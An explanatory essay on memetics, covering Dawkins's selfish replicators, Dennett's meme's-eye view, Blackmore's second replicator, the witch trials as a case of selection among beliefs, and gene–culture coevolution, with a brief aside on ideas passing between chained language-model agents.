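# Memetics and the claim that ideas pursue their own propagation

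## Replicators, selection and the idea of the meme

Memetics is a research programme that explains culture by natural selection among units of culture called memes. The Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* for anything people copy from mind to mind, such as a tune, a catch-phrase, a way of making pots or the idea of God. (Its use for internet jokes is later and narrower.) Dawkins proposed that memes spread much as genes do, and that some spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they benefit the people who hold them. A person who holds an idea and may pass it on is called its host, a term from the study of parasites.

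The proposal leans on an account of natural selection so general that genes do not appear in it.

### The conditions for natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
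3. Inheritance: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. Lewontin's simplest example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. The proportions of the two strains change because they divide at different speeds.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives numbers for a case of the same shape. Individuals of type A split in two every day, those of type B every second day, and the daughters take after their parent. Each type then grows by a constant factor $\lambda$ per day, which solves

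$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the chance of reaching age $x$ and $m(x)$ is the number of offspring at that age. For A the sum has a single term, $2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For B it is $2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Start with one individual of each type, and after ten days there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs: A has gone from half of the population to 97 per cent. Yet every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, and none of them takes anything from another. A wins on speed alone.

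Godfrey-Smith also shows that Lewontin's third condition is stronger than necessary. If tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children people have. Parents must pass on the trait, but they need not pass on the reproductive advantage it gave them.

In another respect the conditions are too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that the variation has to cause the difference in reproduction. If a technician accidentally pours most of the B cells down the sink, A's share rises as it did before, but by chance, which biologists call drift. The distinction matters for culture, since a religion may have become common because of something in its doctrine or because its followers happened to have better ships.

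The conditions apply whatever the individuals are made of and however offspring come to resemble their parents, and Lewontin says explicitly that the inheritance could be cultural. Darwin had already applied natural selection to language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), he took from the linguist Max Müller the idea that words and grammatical forms struggle for life in every language, with the shorter and easier ones gaining ground, and he insisted that the survival of favoured words is literally natural selection. The idea that culture evolves by selection was therefore about a century old when Dawkins took it up, and what he added came from a particular way of looking at genes.

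### The gene's-eye view

Most of *The Selfish Gene* is about biology, and its argument depends on a distinction between replicators and vehicles. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose own structure passes into the copies. A vehicle, which the book usually calls a "survival machine", is what replicators build and are carried in. In ordinary biology the replicators are genes and the vehicles are organisms. Selection acts first on vehicles, since a fox starves or survives as a whole animal. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" for whatever meets the environment as a cohesive whole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains. But a fox lives only a few years, and its particular combination of genes dies with it. Dawkins remarks that Elizabeth II descended directly from William the Conqueror and quite probably carried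 none of his genes, because each generation halves an ancestor's contribution. Only the gene, in the form of its copies, lasts long enough for selection to accumulate changes in it.

A gene that helps a fox survive and reproduce also gets copied, so it usually makes little difference whether one counts the advantage to the gene or to the animal. But the two can conflict. Lewontin describes genes in the house mouse that get into more than half of a male's working sperm, although mice with two copies die or are sterile. These genes do nothing for the mouse, and persist because they promote their own transmission.

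Replicators can also do without a vehicle. Lewontin reports experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. When the chemical was present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original RNA every 4.1, but both doubled every minute without it. The mutant was a better replicator only in a certain environment, and the same qualification applies to memes.

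In a line reprinted in Stewart-Williams's *Top 12 Richard Dawkins Quotes*, Dawkins describes both an elephant's DNA and a virus as "Copy Me" programmes. He says the elephant's version differs only in including a very long digression, which is to build an elephant first.

Dawkins uses "selfish" as shorthand, since genes have no wishes. He explains that "genes are trying to increase their numbers" means that the genes whose effects we now see tend to be those that behave in ways that increase their numbers. This describes which copies are still around, without attributing purpose to anything.

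Dawkins attributes a replicator's success to its longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many further copies come from it) and copying-fidelity (how closely each matches its source). He thinks the longevity of any single copy matters least. Fidelity matters because selection can accumulate small improvements only if they survive copying.

Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection requires very little copying fidelity. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation, so no fixed standard of accuracy applies, and a population can evolve by natural selection without containing any replicators in Dawkins's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cultural evolution also separates selection from replication, in four nested frameworks that it takes from Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Dan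 Sperber. The loosest only tracks how common various cultural types are over time. A stricter one explains today's distribution by yesterday's. A selectional account adds that some types, such as a particular design of tool, spread because they suit local demands better. The replicator account, the strictest, adds that the tools, or the ideas behind them, make copies of themselves in a way that closely parallels the copying of genes. Evidence that culture changes by selection is therefore not in itself evidence for memes.

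### The 1976 chapter

Dawkins turned to culture because he was dissatisfied with his fellow Darwinians' explanations of it. They explained tribal religion, for instance, as a way of binding together a species that hunted in packs. He found such explanations plausible up to a point, but he did not see how they could account for the immense differences between human cultures. He therefore proposed to stop treating the gene as the only basis for thinking about evolution. He wrote that if he had to bet on one law that holds for life anywhere in the universe, it would be that life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities. DNA is the replicator that prevails on Earth, and he suggested that human culture had recently produced another.

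Dawkins's best non-human example is the saddleback, a bird of the islands off New Zealand. P. F. Jenkins found about nine songs on the island where he worked. Young males learned them from territorial neighbours, and a comparison of fathers with sons showed that the songs were not inherited genetically. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, by repeating a note or combining parts of two songs, and the new version stayed stable for years as younger males learned it accurately. This is a good example of variation and inheritance outside the genes. It is less clearly a case of selection, because Dawkins mentions no song that spread faster than the others because of how it sounded.

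Dawkins argues that human memes pass from brain to brain by imitation "in the broad sense". They compete chiefly for the limited time and attention of the brains that hold them, but also for airtime, newspaper columns and library shelves. He applies the qualities of a good replicator to memes and suggests ways to measure their success: citations for a scientific idea, the number of people whistling a tune in the street, or shop sales for a style of shoe. Some memes, such as stiletto heels, spread fast and fade, while others, such as Jewish religious law, last for thousands of years, which he attributes to the permanence of written records.

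Dawkins admits that he is on "shaky ground" when it comes to fidelity. Scientists alter ideas when they pass them on, and he says he has done this with the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers, changing the emphasis and blending them with other people's. He has three replies. First, ideas may only appear to blend because many small units act together, as the genes for skin colour do. Second, the size of the unit is a matter of convenience, so if a broadcaster uses one phrase of Beethoven's ninth symphony as a call-sign, that phrase counts as a meme. Third, people who understand Darwin's theory share some essential core of it, however differently they would put it. Dawkins identifies the meme with this core, and the differences are "by definition, not part of the meme". This last reply is weaker than it looks, because it makes fidelity true by stipulation and leaves open whether people share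 the core because each copied it from someone else or because each worked it out from hints.

Dawkins's longest example is religion. He argues that the idea of God has high "survival value", meaning value for a meme among other memes, because it is psychologically appealing. It offers an answer to deep questions and a promise that the next world will put right the injustices of this one. The threat of hell fire frightens people into observance, so it and the idea of God reinforce each other. Faith, which he defines as trust without evidence, protects the beliefs associated with it by discouraging inquiry that might dislodge them. He compares an organised church, with its rituals, laws, music and buildings, to a set of genes that have evolved to work well together.

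Celibacy is Dawkins's cleverest example, because a gene for it could not ordinarily last. If marriage takes up time and attention that a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock, a rule of celibacy that priests pass on to boys could outlast a rule that allows marriage, even though the priests would not pass on their genes. Dawkins offers this "for the sake of argument" and gives no evidence that celibate priests recruit more than married ones.

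Some of Dawkins's colleagues objected that "psychological appeal" explains nothing unless we know why brains find such ideas appealing, and that the answer must lie in how such brains helped their owners' genes survive. Dawkins agreed that brains have genetic advantages. He replied that biologists look for advantage to genes only because genes are replicators, and that if memes are a second replicator, their evolution need not benefit genes. This reply works only if memes are replicators, which was the point in dispute.

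The chapter's "one serious point", as he calls it, holds up fairly well despite this difficulty. Anyone who talks about the survival value of a cultural trait has to specify whose survival they mean. Biologists had considered the gene, the individual, the group and the species, but not the possibility that a cultural trait might have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

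### How literally to take it

According to the anthropologist Robert Aunger, in *What's the matter with memes?*, Dawkins wanted an example of a second replicator to show that Darwinian reasoning is not confined to genes. He did not set out to found a science. In the chapter on memes, he calls his development of the theory speculative, and he closes by saying that people can use foresight to rebel against both selfish genes and selfish memes.

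Dawkins is less consistent about how literally he means his claims about memes. He says that purpose in memes is "only a metaphor", as it is in genes. But a few pages earlier he quotes with approval his colleague Nicholas Humphrey, who says that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically" and that a person who plants one in another's mind literally parasitises that person's brain. *Issues in Cultural Evolution 2.1* (2017), a close reading on the culture blog New Savanna, points out that the quotation lets Dawkins make the literal claim in someone else's words. It also points out that the agent keeps changing, from a scientist who passes on an idea, to the idea propagating itself, and later to brains that do the copying. Dawkins can always replace the metaphor with a mechanism that biologists understand in detail when he is writing about genes, but in 1976 he had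 no such mechanism for memes.

Aunger records that by 1982 Dawkins had pulled back in two ways. His original examples of memes had included behaviour and manufactured objects as well as things in people's heads, but he now restricted the meme to information residing in the brain. He also wrote that the idea's main value might lie less in explaining human culture than in "sharpening our perspective of genetic natural selection". Others, notably the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had larger hopes for it. The research programme that grew up around the word later declined.

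Dawkins sounds bolder again in old age. Thu Vân's *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins* reports that he told an audience in Seoul in September 2026 that Darwinian selection "inevitably follows" wherever a self-replicating entity exists. In 1976 he was more careful, saying that new replicators would almost inevitably tend to start an evolutionary process, provided that certain other conditions held. The older wording is better because a replicator whose variants all spread equally well undergoes no selection.

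### A weak claim and a strong one

Two different claims run together in the chapter, and they need different evidence.

The weak claim is that some ideas spread without benefiting their hosts. Dawkins gives a small example when he complains that a broadcaster spoiled his enjoyment of Beethoven by using a phrase of the music as its call-sign. The phrase got into his head and did him no good. But it got there because a radio station kept playing it for the station's own reasons, so the example doesn't require the phrase to have evolved towards anything. One can therefore accept the weak claim and still think that the concept of the meme is mistaken.

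The strong claim is that some features of ideas exist because they help those ideas spread. For the threat of hell fire, this means that religious teachings once varied in whether they included the threat, that those with it won and kept more believers because of it, and that this is why the doctrine includes it today. Each step could be false. Showing that the threat helps a religion spread is also not enough, because a feature can have a useful effect but exist for another reason. Priests might have added the threat because obedient congregations suited them. Dawkins considers this possibility but dismisses it because he doubts "the priests were that clever". That is an opinion, and priests would not have needed to be very clever to do this.

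Neither claim implies that ideas are harmful. A good method for making pots may serve the potter and also have features that help it spread, and Dawkins counts the ideas of Socrates and Copernicus among his successful memes. The strong claim is about why an idea has a particular feature, whether the idea is benign or harmful.

The question is relevant again because people are no longer the only readers who pass texts on. A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text in response. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read documents, write files and send messages. Many agents also keep a memory file of notes that they write in one session and read back into the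 context window in a later one. When one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt, the second may repeat it to a third verbatim, paraphrase it or drop it. According to Thu Vân's report, Dawkins told his Seoul audience that the internet and modern AI algorithms give memes an "optimal ecosystem" in which to mutate and proliferate. In a chain of agents, the host of an idea is an agent, and what the agent holds of the idea beyond its training is text in a context window or a memory file, which an observer can compare with the original.

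## The meme's-eye view: asking who benefits from an idea

Although the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for memes through the 1990s, in *Memes* (Dennett, 1998) he called Dawkins's chapter "hardly a theory at all" because it offered no mathematical models, quantitative predictions or survey of the evidence. Other biologists who worked on cultural evolution had done better in these respects, but Dennett thought they had all missed Dawkins's new answer to an old lawyers' question, *cui bono?*, or "who benefits?"

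### An ant on a stalk of grass

According to *The Evolution of Culture* (Dennett, 1999), historians and anthropologists usually treat a culture as a stock of goods that people own, look after and trade. On this view, an item succeeds because of how it helps or harms people. A new way of building houses spreads because people see advantages in it. Coca-Cola bottles are found all over the world because more and more people prefer to buy a Coke. If advertising has fooled the buyers, the wishes that matter are those of the advertisers and the company that hired them.

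Dennett accepts that we can explain some ideas by what they do for the people who hold them. Biologists explain a nest or a burrow in much the same way, by what it does for the animal that owns it. But animals also carry fleas, and biologists don't explain fleas by any benefit to the animal.

Dennett's main example is an ant that climbs a stalk of grass because a lancet fluke, a tiny parasitic worm, has invaded its brain. The climb does the ant no good, but it helps flukes, which have to get into the gut of a sheep to reproduce, because a sheep is more likely to swallow an ant that has climbed. It doesn't help the particular worm that controls the ant. In a footnote, Dennett follows the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson in pointing out that this worm dies without passing on its genes, and that the climb instead benefits its near-clones in other parts of the ant.

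Dennett draws from this the general rule that a benefit explains why something exists only if it feeds back into the copying of a replicator. For example, the benefit to flukes explains why ants climb only if flukes that steer ants leave more descendants than flukes that don't. The rule extends to culture if people copy cultural items from one another, because an effect that gets an item copied more often can then feed back in the same way. The item itself therefore belongs on the list of possible beneficiaries, along with the person, the group and the advertiser.

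This conclusion is modest, since it adds a possible answer without showing that it is ever the right one. It also depends on the assumption that people copy ideas, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber denies that they copy most cultural items at all. The comparison with the fluke may also exaggerate how well ideas can manipulate people, because flukes have had a very long time to evolve their control over ants, while most rumours are recent. Dennett himself says that a meme is more like a virus, which is little more than a string of nucleic acid in a protein coat and relies on its host's machinery to make copies. Ideas can similarly spread through what people already do, which is talk, teach and imitate.

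### Parasites, commensals and mutualists

Biologists classify the organisms that live in or on a host by their effect on its fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants it leaves. Parasites lower it, commensals make no difference, and mutualists raise it. Dennett expects memes to fall along a continuum that includes all three kinds. He doesn't apply the labels to his own cultural examples, but most of them are easy to place. A better fishhook design is a mutualist, since people who use it catch more fish and can feed more grandchildren. The small changes in pronunciation that spread through a community are probably commensals. Dennett presumes that they make speech slightly more efficient, but he allows that they may spread only because of some quirk of human taste. The belief that aliens abduct people looks like a parasite, because he counts it among the memes that are a menace and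 spread through flaws in human decision-making.

Dennett insists that the meme's-eye view assumes nothing about whether a meme is harmful, and he offers it as a neutral way to compare explanations of why memes spread. The usual explanation, that people spread an item because they correctly see that it is good for them, remains possible. But they may also wrongly believe it is good for them, not notice it at all, or spread it despite being "positively dead set against" it. He compares memes such as arithmetic, which people value and take trouble to teach, to domesticated animals, and others to rats, which thrive around people who keep trying to get rid of them.

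One of his statements fits poorly with this neutrality. He writes that the "ultimate beneficiary" in culture is the meme itself, and he means this even of fishhooks. The statement is best read as a convention for describing how ideas spread. People copy a good fishhook because it helps them catch food, so the benefit to people counts as a cause of the design's spread. Under this convention even the most useful idea is "selfish", which is harmless as long as readers don't take the label as a factual finding.

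A more practical problem is that genetic fitness is a poor measure of benefit for modern people. Contraception reduces the number of a person's descendants, so by the biologist's definition it is a parasite. Most people who use it would find that absurd. Dennett recognizes that once people have acquired tastes that their genes did not give them, we have to judge benefit by those tastes, and our judgments will differ: "One person's scholarly connoisseurship is another person's addiction to trash." The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis went further in *Parasites of the Mind* (2018). They apply the term "mental parasites" to certain systems of false belief that spread regardless of the interests of the people who hold them, and do not equate it with biologically harmful culture. This usage is better, though anyone who adopts it has to say what those interests are.

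Dennett argues that humans have not evolved to ignore one another, even though some memes do harm, because the ability to learn from others has so far done more good than harm. That ability spreads parasitic memes such as the story about aliens, but it also spreads useful ones such as fishhooks and writing.

That ability also changes what people want. Dennett imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook, which inspires her to enrol on a culinary course. The course is so badly organised that she starts a student protest. The protest succeeds, and she ends up leading a movement for educational reform and wishing she had a law degree. Each new goal appeals to her because of a preference she already has. The biologist E. O. Wilson had written that genes hold culture on a leash, and Dennett replies that they are more like a launching pad. This is his best argument against stopping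 at the usual view, which takes people's wants as given and uses them to explain culture. If culture supplies many of those wants, that explanation leaves out how people came to have them.

### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Dennett thinks it is legitimate to say that the ant climbs "so that" a sheep will eat the fluke, even though this sounds like crediting a worm with a plan. He uses two terms of his own to explain why.

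The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent, working out what it would believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to do whatever is most rational. People follow a game of chess this way when they work out a player's best move and expect the player to make it. Historians take this stance toward builders when they explain a style of building by what its builders wanted. In the meme's-eye view, we apply the stance to the idea itself, working out what a belief would be like if it were trying to spread and then checking whether the belief is like that.

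A free-floating rationale is a reason why a feature exists that no mind ever had in view. Dennett attributes such reasons to "Mother Nature" rather than to the organisms themselves. Infected ants climb grass for a reason, but neither the ant nor the fluke knows it. Similarly, people like sugar because such likings helped their ancestors survive, but they don't eat it in order to have more grandchildren.

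Dennett's example of white-tailed deer is even closer to the cultural case, because humans do the selecting. He recalls that early hunters in New England saw deer bound away with their white tails bobbing. Deer there seldom do this now and are more likely to hide silently in the undergrowth, apparently because hunters with guns shot the ones that offered a white target. The deer did not plan this change, and the hunters are unlikely to have wanted deer that were harder to find. Dennett suspects that much of culture also came about through many deliberate acts whose combined effect nobody intended.

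Saying that a belief has a certain feature "in order to" spread is shorthand for a history of selection, like the one Dawkins's account of hell fire requires. That history is hard to find. Some critics think such language still implicitly attributes minds to ideas.

### From idle drumming to deliberate design

Authors and advertisers act for reasons, so a theory of culture has to connect mindless selection with deliberate design. Dennett takes the connection from Darwin, who opened *On the Origin of Species* with animal breeders. Some breeders set out to produce a new strain, which Darwin called methodical selection. Many more simply bred from their best dogs and altered the breed without meaning to, as happened with King Charles's spaniel. Darwin called this unconscious selection. Both are special cases of natural selection in which the animals' environment includes people with preferences.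 Dennett adds genetic engineering as the most deliberate case, since an engineer depends less on the variation already in the herd.

He then takes music through the same stages, in what he calls a just-so story. A distant ancestor sits on a log and bangs it with a stick, because the noise is slightly more pleasant than silence. Others join in. The drumming may frighten off food or waste energy and still catch on, because it only needs listeners who tend to imitate. Then some of the drummers start to hum, and some hums are catchier than others. The people who start the catchy ones enjoy the attention, so they keep varying their humming in ways that hold it, though nobody is trying to improve humming itself.

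By the time of Bach, selection had become methodical. Bach built his chorale cantatas on hymn tunes that congregations had hummed for generations, and he reworked them using notation, keyboards and an explicit theory of counterpoint. But a composer can't control what other people will whistle. Dennett quotes a 1955 essay in which Leonard Bernstein, who later composed *West Side Story*, admits that he and a friend, annoyed at the low standard of popular songs, tried to write a hit and failed. Similarly, advertisers design jingles to be memorable but can't ensure that the public will remember them.

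Dennett's story shows that small steps can lead from mindless selection to deliberate design, though it isn't evidence about how music began, and he doesn't claim it is. It also shows that human choice can be a form of selection, so an item can owe its success to both. When the Cree of northern Canada took up snowmobiles, they chose them for good reasons, and Dennett counts those choices as the selection, just as a breeder's choices select dachshunds with short legs.

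Dennett uses the same comparison, less successfully, to answer the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had objected that the ingenuity and beauty of cultural products come from the minds that invent them, so the "mutations" are already well directed before any selection begins. Dennett says that this is merely artificial selection. But a breeder has to choose among whatever puppies are born, while Bach composed the variations he chose among. The comparison explains how a good variant becomes common, but doesn't show how much of its quality was there from the start. If most of it was, selection explains why people still sing Bach's cantatas, but little of why they are good.

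### Blackmore's second replicator

Dennett offers a point of view, whereas the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who wrote *The Meme Machine* (1999), defends a thesis. *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) defines a meme as whatever people imitate, whether it is in a brain, on paper or in the shape of a pot. Some critics have complained that nobody has shown that memes exist. On this definition they plainly do, since people copy words and bicycles. But the definition doesn't explain how culture works, so the content of her theory has to lie in what she goes on to say about memes.

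The definition excludes contagious laughter, because one person's laugh triggers another's without being copied. Blackmore also doubts that it covers the blue tits that learned to open milk bottles on English doorsteps in the twentieth century. Tits already tear at bark and leaves, so a bird that came across a torn foil cap may have discovered the cream for itself and learned to look for bottles, without copying a technique from another bird.

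Blackmore uses the term memeplex for a group of memes that survive better together than alone. Her examples include religions, conspiracy theories, financial institutions and scientific theories. The idea goes back to Dawkins's description of a church as a set of mutually supporting memes, and it implies that a weak or unwelcome belief can spread by being grouped with attractive ones.

Her main claim is that when our ancestors became able to imitate accurately enough, they let loose a second replicator, which has evolved for its own benefit ever since. Being useful to people is only one way a meme can be copied. On this point she disagrees with gene–culture coevolution, which treats culture as a second inheritance system shaped by evolved ways of learning. As she describes that theory, cultural items are not replicators, and the benefit ultimately goes to genes.

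The disagreement is sharpest over the origin of language. Most theorists ask what advantage language gave to early humans' genes. Blackmore proposes that language began as a parasite on brains that could imitate sounds and only later became a partner, and that the human brain grew so large because of the demand for ever better imitation. Her proposal is hard to test because both sides agree that brains and language shaped each other, and because good imitators pick up useful skills along with useless habits.

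Blackmore also has an explanation for why some cultural copying has become more accurate. People who learn a song by ear copy the product, so one singer's mistake can reach the next. A factory that makes thousands of discs from one original avoids this, because damage to one disc isn't copied to the others. Genes are copied in the second way. Blackmore was born with two fingers joined, and her children have ordinary hands because she passed on her genes and not the shape of her hand. She takes the spread of printing and digital storage as a sign that memes are evolving toward the better method. She may be right, but people built presses and factories for their own reasons, which seem enough to explain the trend.

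### The witch trials

Blackmore needs an example of a cultural item that flourished without benefiting any person or group, and she uses the European witch trials, in which courts executed some forty to fifty thousand people, most of them women. (She calls the trials medieval, but most of them took place after the Middle Ages.) Her evidence comes from *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry 2019), which begins by noting that the beliefs behind the trials look designed to produce more trials. People believed that witches met at sabbats, night gatherings led by the Devil, so any witch could name accomplices. They also believed that witches could fly, so the accomplices might live in distant towns. And because courts saw witchcraft as a secret and exceptionally dangerous crime, they could drop the normal restrictions on torture, and tortured suspects confessed and named others.

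Earlier scholars looked for people who had designed the witch hunts for their own gain. They suspected clerics, rich men who wanted to divert the anger of the poor, men who wanted to keep women down, and officials who were after the victims' money. Hofhuis and Boudry report that specialists now reject all of these as general explanations. Trials were slow and expensive, and the persecutors rarely ended up with the property of the dead. About a quarter of the victims were men, and the accusers were often women. The hunts also set neighbours against one another rather than uniting communities against a common enemy. The documents show that people were afraid of witches.

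Hofhuis and Boudry instead propose selection among different versions of beliefs about witches. Around 1590, after a long spell of bad weather, a boy in Trier described a sabbat he had attended and the people he saw there. Inquisitors had usually been satisfied with up to twenty names from a suspect, but one suspect in this region gave sixty. Hundreds of people were burned, among them Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets, chronicles and sermons spread the story, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in the trials, wrote a well-known book on how to conduct them. Large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof became more prominent in beliefs about witches elsewhere, and similar mass trials followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg.

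In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to picture a modest dance nearby with just a few witches. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions, and trials that small attracted little notice elsewhere. So the versions of the belief that happened to cause the largest trials also got the most publicity, and later versions built on them. The trials ruined Trier's reputation, and its own records from a few decades later contain anguished accounts of them.

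Some people did try to design a witch-hunt. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches as he had. But he mentions the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how much the idea of the sabbat could help his cause.

The witch trials also complicate what Dennett says about his drummers. He expects milder versions of a harmful habit to replace harsher ones, other things being equal, because healthy hosts are easier to find. Here other things were not equal. The deaths were what made the news, so the deadlier versions did better for some decades. Persecutions became milder again only from the 1630s onwards, after the enormous hunts of the early seventeenth century had provoked resistance.

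Most historians of witchcraft would offer a more local explanation. Robin Briggs asks for "a more finely grained picture", in which the weight of old quarrels, failed harvests and legal procedure differs from place to place. Julian Goodare thinks that accusations of witchcraft were only about witchcraft, which people believed was a terrible danger and acted against. Brian Levack comes closest to the memetic account, though he doesn't use the concept of memes. In his reconstruction, an inquisitor took his questions from a manual and added something new, either from the charges in the case or from his own imagination. These additions then appeared in later manuals and trials.

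Hofhuis and Boudry also claim that the twists that lasted were the ones that made trials bigger. Someone could test this by searching manuals and trial records to see whether details from large trials recur more often than details from small ones. The article relies on a handful of famous outbreaks, and Hofhuis has since made the case at book length in *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting* (2024).

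Leeson and Russ (2018), in *Witch Trials*, argue that the Catholic and Protestant churches used trials to compete for followers, which would make the churches the beneficiaries. They gathered data on more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries and on more than 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. Trials were more intense where the churches competed more intensely, while weather, income and state capacity did not matter in comparison. Ordinary people had believed in witches for centuries before the trials. Leeson and Russ note that Pope Alexander IV had to issue a canon in 1258 to prevent prosecutions, and that church authorities had entirely reversed their position by 1550.

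Hofhuis and Boudry reject older theories of religious rivalry partly because Catholics often persecuted Catholics. That objection does not apply to Leeson and Russ's theory, because a church that competes by offering protection from witches would naturally look for them among its own people. But the new beliefs took shape in the fifteenth century, before there were any Protestants to compete with, and rivalry explains where trials multiplied better than it explains why people came to believe that witches could fly. A defender of memes could treat the rivalry as part of the environment in which some versions of the belief did well. Still, if the churches did gain followers, then somebody benefited, and the claim that nobody did was a large part of the reason for bringing in memes.

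The philosopher of science Margaret Farrell, writing in Nautilus, makes the simpler objection that calling witch beliefs selfish only repeats that witch-hunting was self-reinforcing. She suggests that many people may have gone along with a few convinced believers, as subjects in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments agreed with a majority that lines of plainly different lengths matched. She is right that the word "selfish" explains nothing. But the claim that these beliefs accumulated piece by piece, because bigger trials got more attention, adds a history of selection, which a self-reinforcing practice need not have. Farrell also grants that conformity leaves unclear why these particular beliefs spread.

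### What the view predicts

If people simply spread what they like, the success of an item should follow from how much they like it. Some arithmetic shows where the meme's-eye view departs from this. Suppose that each holder of a story tells it to $c$ new people a week, that each of them takes it up with probability $a$, and that a holder keeps telling it for $T$ weeks. Each holder then produces, on average,

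$$R = c\,a\,T$$

new holders, and the story spreads as long as $R$ is greater than 1. A more likeable story should have a higher $a$, and probably a higher $T$. But $c$ can vary for reasons that have little to do with liking.

Suppose that 30 per cent of hearers accept one version of an idea, and that each holder tells one new person a week for ten weeks. Each holder then produces three new holders on average, so $R = 3$. A second version appeals to only 20 per cent of hearers but includes a duty to warn others, so its holders tell two new people a week and $R = 4$. If each version starts with one holder and has plenty of new hearers, the fifth round brings 243 new holders of the first and 1,024 of the second, so the less attractive version spreads faster. Epidemiologists calculate the spread of diseases in the same way, and, as Farrell points out about such models, the calculation does not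 require the word "meme".

The meme's-eye view therefore gives us reason to look for features that make people repeat a meme more often without making it more welcome, such as a duty to convert others or a demand for the names of accomplices. It also gives us reason to expect that some memes will persist among people who would be glad to be rid of them. An account based on what people like gives no reason to expect either, unless an advertiser or a church wants the meme to spread.

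Defenders of that account can always rescue it by stretching the word "like". The historian Wolfgang Behringer writes that the misery of the trials weighed on most of the officials who ran them. A defender could truthfully say that these officials still preferred burning witches to leaving them at large, but if whatever people do counts as what they like, the account no longer predicts anything. Memeticists may be tempted to do the same by calling whatever spreads "fit". *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, criticizes Dennett for letting nearly every interesting parameter of natural selection vary, which sometimes makes it hard to tell what the theory claims about the world. Boudry and Hofhuis address a related challenge from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. They accept that talk of memes is empty or superfluous unless it explains something that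 human purposes do not, and they reject the view that all of culture consists of selfish agents.

Measuring how much people like an item before anyone knows whether it will spread prevents either side from fitting its explanation to the result. A researcher could ask people how much they value each of two versions of a story, make sure that nobody is paying to promote either, and then count how often people pass each one on. If the better-liked version is always shared more, people's preferences are enough to explain the difference, without memes.

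## Gene–culture coevolution and the decline of memetics

People often adopt a custom because most of their neighbours follow it, or because someone they admire does, without much of an opinion about the custom itself. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson built a theory of culture on such habits of learning. They published their first model in 1976, the year of *The Selfish Gene*, and Boyd's student Joseph Henrich later extended the theory. Boyd and Richerson called it dual inheritance theory, because people inherit genes from their parents and culture from a much wider circle. Most researchers now call it gene–culture coevolution, and it has become the leading Darwinian account of culture, as memeticists had hoped their own theory would.

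### Why people learn from one another

Boyd and Richerson treat the capacity for culture as an adaptation, meaning that natural selection on genes favoured it because it helped those who had it survive and reproduce. Finding things out for oneself can be difficult or dangerous. Somebody who tests wild mushrooms by eating them may die, so it is safer to eat what others eat. Boyd and Richerson call this the costly information hypothesis.

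The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying doesn't automatically make a population better off, even when it takes less effort than learning alone. Suppose a good way of finding food is worth 10 units and discovering it alone uses up 2, leaving discoverers with 8. A lone copier among discoverers gets nearly the full 10, so copiers multiply. But copiers never check whether a method still works, so as they become common and conditions change, more of them copy outdated methods. Their gain falls until it reaches 8, where the two kinds coexist. The population is then exactly as well off as when everyone learned alone.

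Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that culture does raise average fitness if people copy selectively. People who try things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard do better than those who always experiment or always copy. Whether culture raises average fitness therefore depends on how people decide what to copy and from whom.

### Transmission biases

In *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, Chvaja (2020) argues that a population whose members copied one another at random would be unlikely to keep a useful habit. This problem led to the work on transmission biases, which are tendencies to learn some variants more than others.

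Conformist bias is a tendency to take up the majority's variant more often than its share of the population alone would lead one to expect. Say that 60 per cent of a village fish with nets. Someone who copies one villager at random has a 60 per cent chance of using a net. Someone who watches three villagers, picked at random, and does what most of them do has a chance of

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

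where $p$ is the share of villagers with nets. For $p = 0.6$ this comes to about 65 per cent. If every generation learns in this way, the share climbs to 72, 80, 90 and then 97 per cent by the fifth generation. Had nets started at 40 per cent, they would have dropped to 3 per cent in the same time. The rule favours whatever is common, whether or not it catches more fish. It is still a good rule for a newcomer, as long as the villagers had some reason for settling on their method. It also makes the members of a group more alike and preserves differences between neighbouring groups.

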